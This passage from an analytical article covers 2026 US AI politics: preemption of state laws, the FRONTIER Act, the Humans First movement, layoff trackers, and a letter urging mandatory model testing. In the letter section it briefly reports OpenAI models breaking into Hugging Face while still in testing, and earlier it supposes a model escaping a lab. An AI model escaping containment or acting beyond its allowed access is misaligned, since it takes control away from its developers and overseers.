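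Steinhauser told The Washington Times (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was doing "the bidding of Big Tech," and that the framework offered "no path to accountability" for developers whose products cause harm. The second claim is wrong if taken literally, because the White House wanted states to keep enforcing their general laws against AI developers, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. It also wanted to stop states from penalizing a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct, such as a hacker's use of its model. But if a model escaped from a laboratory on its own, no third party would be involved, so general laws would presumably still apply to the company that built it.

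Steinhauser is much closer to the truth about preventing harm. The White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. It wanted national security agencies to understand what frontier models could do and to plan for the dangers, partly in consultation with the developers. Its framework would not require companies to test models before releasing them. Kim and O'Brien (2026) noted in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* that the framework did not address out-of-control AI agents or the widespread replacement of human workers. Steinhauser discussed the omission of worker replacement with them and dismissed the job training proposals as "tinkering at the edges."

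Blackburn, whose defection had sunk the moratorium, welcomed the framework as a road map. She had her own bill, which would make developers guard against foreseeable harm to users, and the White House had now promised protections for children and creators. Some of those who voted against the moratorium in 2025 were therefore open to preemption on better terms. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), described a consensus that Congress should not preempt state laws without passing a national framework. This consensus left open whether such a framework would include safety testing.

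### Preemption in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, still no federal statute overrode state AI laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

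Colorado weakened its law anyway. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it, and in May, before any court ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group.

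The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Their June draft, unlike the moratorium, offered federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The July bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, areas where a state worried about loss of control would probably want to act.

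On November 19, with Democrats due to take over the House in January, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones. This fits Steinhauser's original argument about states as laboratories, since a state could still try a stricter test and Congress could later copy it.

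A floor gives the industry much less of what it wanted, because companies could still face different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, when the bill still had the stronger form of preemption.

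## Organizing Trump supporters for mandatory AI testing

While the White House was preparing its December 2025 order against state AI laws, Steinhauser argued that Trump had misread his supporters. He said in *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*, a Washington Post story carried by the Daily Herald, that a "small cabal of tech bros" was pressuring the president and that "MAGA is his base, and MAGA is not for this." (The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.) If Steinhauser was right, Republicans could vote for testing requirements without fearing their voters, and Trump might eventually have to accept some.

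In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. The parties barely differed, with Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* giving Pew's figures as 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats. But Pew's question was not about Trump's policy, and people who dislike AI in their daily lives can still trust the president to deal with it.

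In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, where Steinhauser is a board member, 77 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails on AI. Guardrails are easy to favor before anyone has explained what they are or what they would slow down. Quinnipiac, a university pollster without Steinhauser's stake in the answer, found that 74 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Amy Kremer, a Trump activist who campaigns for AI rules, cited that figure in an April 2026 op-ed in The Washington Times, but it covers all Americans, so it is weak evidence of what Trump's voters think.

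None of these polls shows that concern about AI decides votes. A Republican who wants guardrails may still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. In 2026 Alex Bores, a New York Democrat known for his work on AI regulation, lost a primary in which the AI industry opposed him, though one Democratic primary is a poor guide to Trump's voters. Better evidence for Steinhauser is that three Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, publicly opposed Trump's attempt to block state AI laws. They risked losing support, so they presumably judged that their voters would at least forgive them, but this does not show that Trump's base is in revolt over AI.

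### Amy Kremer and Humans First

Early in 2026, Steinhauser recommended Kremer to organize these voters. Staff of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, had asked him and others who could lead the conservative half of a new group called Humans First. Kremer had organized some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later founded Women for Trump. She was a leading denier of the 2020 election result and helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

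Kremer's loyalty to Trump would be hard to question, which is a large advantage in a campaign to change his mind. Steinhauser praised her as "a woman of action" who inspires others and knows how to deal with the media. Her history also makes her an easy target. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of a super PAC backed by the venture firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, said that nobody is better at "storming buildings."

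She had other connections to the group besides Steinhauser. She had already met Joe Allen, a writer on technology for Bannon's *War Room*, who had been discussing such a movement with CAIS since the summer of 2025. Humans First also credits one of its advisers, Tom Gaitens, with helping to recruit her.

In January 2026, CAIS managing director Oliver Zhang and a colleague incorporated a group in California that became Humans First. CAIS incubated the group and lent it money to start. Humans First had not repaid the loan when Transformer asked Kremer about it that summer, and she would not say how large it was.

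The group went public in March as a nonpartisan movement, with Kremer running its conservative side and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, running its progressive side. In April it became purely conservative, with Kremer as chair, and began spinning off the progressive side as a separate organization. Kremer explained that people in a movement have to trust each other, and that her supporters and McCoy's disagreed about Trump himself. Transformer also attributed the change in significant part to attacks from pro-industry conservatives. The explanations are compatible, since those critics were using a link to Democrats against her. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties, left the group.

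Humans First then focused much of its effort on data centers. In July it held a national day of protest. More than 30 people came to a local event in Kenilworth, New Jersey, despite heavy rain and wildfire smoke. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the local event, first learned from a journalist that day about Kremer's part in January 6.

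These protesters wanted to stop a building, and few of those who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name, so it would be a stretch to count them as supporters of federal model testing. Even Kremer's own op-ed is mostly about censorship, electricity prices, jobs and children, and mentions the loss of control over AI in only part of one sentence.

### Counting lost jobs

Steinhauser's group uses a layoff tracker to reach people with everyday worries about AI. It launched the public site, JobLoss.ai, in March 2026 to track layoffs linked to AI, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Alliance for Secure AI*.

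The tracker covers mass layoffs since January 1, 2025, and relies on reports from the Associated Press, Reuters, CNBC and other large outlets. It sorts the layoffs into three kinds, according to Michalewski (2026) in *Four tools that measure AI's impact on the job market*. In "explicit" cases, the company cited AI or automation in an official statement. In "blamed" cases, credible media identified AI as the main reason. In "mixed" cases, AI came up alongside other reasons for restructuring. The site also has a contact form for people who have lost their jobs to AI, which is useful to an organizer looking for people to tell their stories.

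The latest total was more than 125,000 jobs in June 2026, but the encyclopedia entry had listed more than 127,000 in April. A running total should not fall unless someone removes or corrects entries, so the number is probably approximate. An earlier figure of about 68,000 covered only the United States, and the larger totals may include layoffs abroad.

It is harder to determine whether AI caused a layoff than to add up the job cuts. Suppose a company loses a big customer, cuts 1,000 jobs and tells investors that AI will let it do more with fewer people. The tracker could correctly list the layoff as explicit, although the company might have cut the same jobs without AI. Executives would often rather talk about AI than admit to weak sales. The tracker can also undercount, because a company that stops hiring graduates because of AI lays nobody off and never appears in the count.

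According to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), employers cited AI for 38,579 American job cuts in May 2026, 40 percent of that month's total. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* reports more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of the year. Both use data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the reasons employers give. These figures support the claim that companies increasingly blame AI for layoffs, but they don't show whether AI caused them.

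*AI and the Labor Market*, from California's Employment Development Department, instead sorts unemployment claims by how exposed each person's last job was to AI. This doesn't rely on employers' explanations, but a rise in claims from exposed jobs could still come from a weak tech market, as Athena STEM Women's *California switches on the first warning light* points out. A Yale study in October 2025 found no discernible evidence that AI was disrupting the labor market, but it came before the layoffs of 2026.

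Even a perfect count of jobs lost to AI would add little to the argument for mandatory testing. A model that passes every safety test can still replace a call center's staff, and a company will probably find a well-behaved model easier to use for that. JobLoss.ai may bring people into Steinhauser's coalition, but testing, the policy he puts first, would not protect their jobs.

### The letter to Trump

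In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser, signed a letter to him that Humans First had organized, Axios' *Scoop* reported. The signers compared advanced AI to aviation and nuclear systems and asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them.

Veterans of the Tea Party were now asking Trump to require approval of AI models, a much bigger demand than testing and closer to a federal license. A testing law makes a company find out what its model can do and perhaps report the results, while an approval law gives an official the power to refuse. Even administration officials who liked testing had backed away from approval, and most of the White House thought light regulation would help America beat China. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order had only required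 companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump repealed it on the first day of his second term.

The signers warned of attacks on critical infrastructure, manipulation of financial markets and help with designing bioweapons, which are mainly dangers of misuse. Tests before deployment could also check whether a model resists correction, but they would come too late to prevent some losses of control. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out while the company was still testing them. A rule to address such accidents would have to cover what happens inside the laboratory, well before anyone applies for approval.

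In June, Trump issued an executive order that let companies voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said explicitly that it created no licensing requirement. But that same month, the export control order against Anthropic kept its two best models offline until July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

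The signers of the letter therefore got some of what they wanted, but in a form that should worry them. A good approval law would specify which models need approval, which tests they must pass and how a company can appeal. Informal pressure on individual companies comes with no such rules, and a president can apply or drop it depending on whether he likes the company.

It is also unclear whether the letter influenced anyone. The White House was already weighing stronger rules when Axios published it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) noted that David Sacks had announced in March that he was stepping away from his White House role, and cited reports that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were pushing for guardrails. Wiles and Bessent had far better access to the president than any of the activists. In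 August an anonymous source told Axios, for *AI scrambles the political map*, that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all." People close to an administration have reasons to belittle a group that embarrasses it, so this comment should not settle the question either.

In December, the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These commitments are broader than the letter because they cover internal controls. An auditor who examines those controls might notice that a company's test environment leaks, which an official looking only at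 a finished model might miss. But the commitments are also weaker than the letter, because they are voluntary and hiring an auditor does not give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

By then the Alliance for Secure AI had asked for far more by suing to freeze new models. The complaint alleges that any development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence is unlawful, as is having AI systems recursively improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of November 13, a day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

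The lawsuit complicates the appeal to Trump's supporters because one of the Alliance's partners in it is Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. The web page for Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) also includes the charge that Trump's trade agenda "serves only himself and his billionaire allies." A bipartisan organization can reasonably sue alongside such a group. But Kremer had split Humans First in April partly because conservatives would not trust a movement with formal ties to the left, and Steinhauser was now giving her critics another tie to cite.

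### The astroturfing charge

Sacks had made the broadest version of the critics' case in November 2025, when he said that public distrust of AI came from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few rich donors associated with effective altruism. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the claim to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and estimated that those donors had spent more than $1 billion. Sacks also cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI. As a venture capitalist with close ties to the technology industry, he has an interest of his own.

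Donors did fund the movement, and Weiss-Blatt is right that much of the organized movement began at the top. The comparison with China proves very little, because the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt called by far the largest donor, replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and sympathizes with it, gave a better answer when he said that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the extinction that worries the billionaires. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, one would expect the public to share the donors' fears. But this answer also means that the voters Steinhauser invokes are mostly worried about something other than losing control of AI, which is awkward for him.

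The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a narrower charge, that effective altruists built Humans First to sneak censorship into conservative politics under the name of safety. The Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, who advises Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group. Its account of the founding largely matches the one in Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of CAIS. The two outlets have opposite interests, but both report that CAIS people incorporated the group. Since Humans First presents itself as grassroots, that origin justifies at least some of the suspicion of astroturfing.

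The charge of censorship is much weaker. In the letter, Humans First asked for tests of whether AI would help with bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, not tests of its political opinions. The Dossier also concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may have come to their doubts about AI on their own, and complains that the organizers "harvested" such views. Finding people who already agree and giving them something to do is ordinary political organizing. The protesters in New Jersey were real people with a local grievance, and a Republican consultant was apparently wrong to claim that the group had posted AI-generated photos of protesters.

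Kremer said that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier and that she was "not for sale." Both statements could be true even though her organization owes money to CAIS. None of this shows who funds the Alliance for Secure AI. The CAIS loan went to Kremer's group, not Steinhauser's, and his documented role in Humans First was recommending Kremer and signing the letter.

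During its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode. It suspected that Musk might be behind some of the opposition. In October 2025 Steinhauser told TechCrunch that OpenAI was trying to silence and intimidate its critics and to discourage other nonprofits from speaking up. He also rejected the idea of a Musk-led conspiracy, since many people in AI safety criticize Musk's own AI company as well. OpenAI had not subpoenaed the Alliance, so he was speaking as an ally of the targets. He could not know the company's motive. A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying its critics, but answering a subpoena takes lawyers, and that expense is much harder on a small nonprofit than on OpenAI.

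Other conservatives argue that Steinhauser has misjudged what benefits Trump's voters. In *MAGA Country Thriving From Tech AI Investments, But Risks Abound*, a piece from the Lexington Institute think tank, Steidler contends that the places that voted for Trump are especially well placed to benefit from the AI boom. The Trump administration, for instance, backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which will supply Microsoft's data centers. Steinhauser answers that voters don't believe executives who are "promising utopia," though construction jobs in Pennsylvania are a more concrete benefit than the one those executives promise.

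This argument is a serious problem for Kremer's campaign against data centers, because stopping one means giving up its jobs and tax revenue for quieter surroundings and perhaps lower electricity bills. It is much weaker against the letter, because a town can have its data center while the government tests the models that will run there, unless testing delays the models so long that companies stop building data centers.
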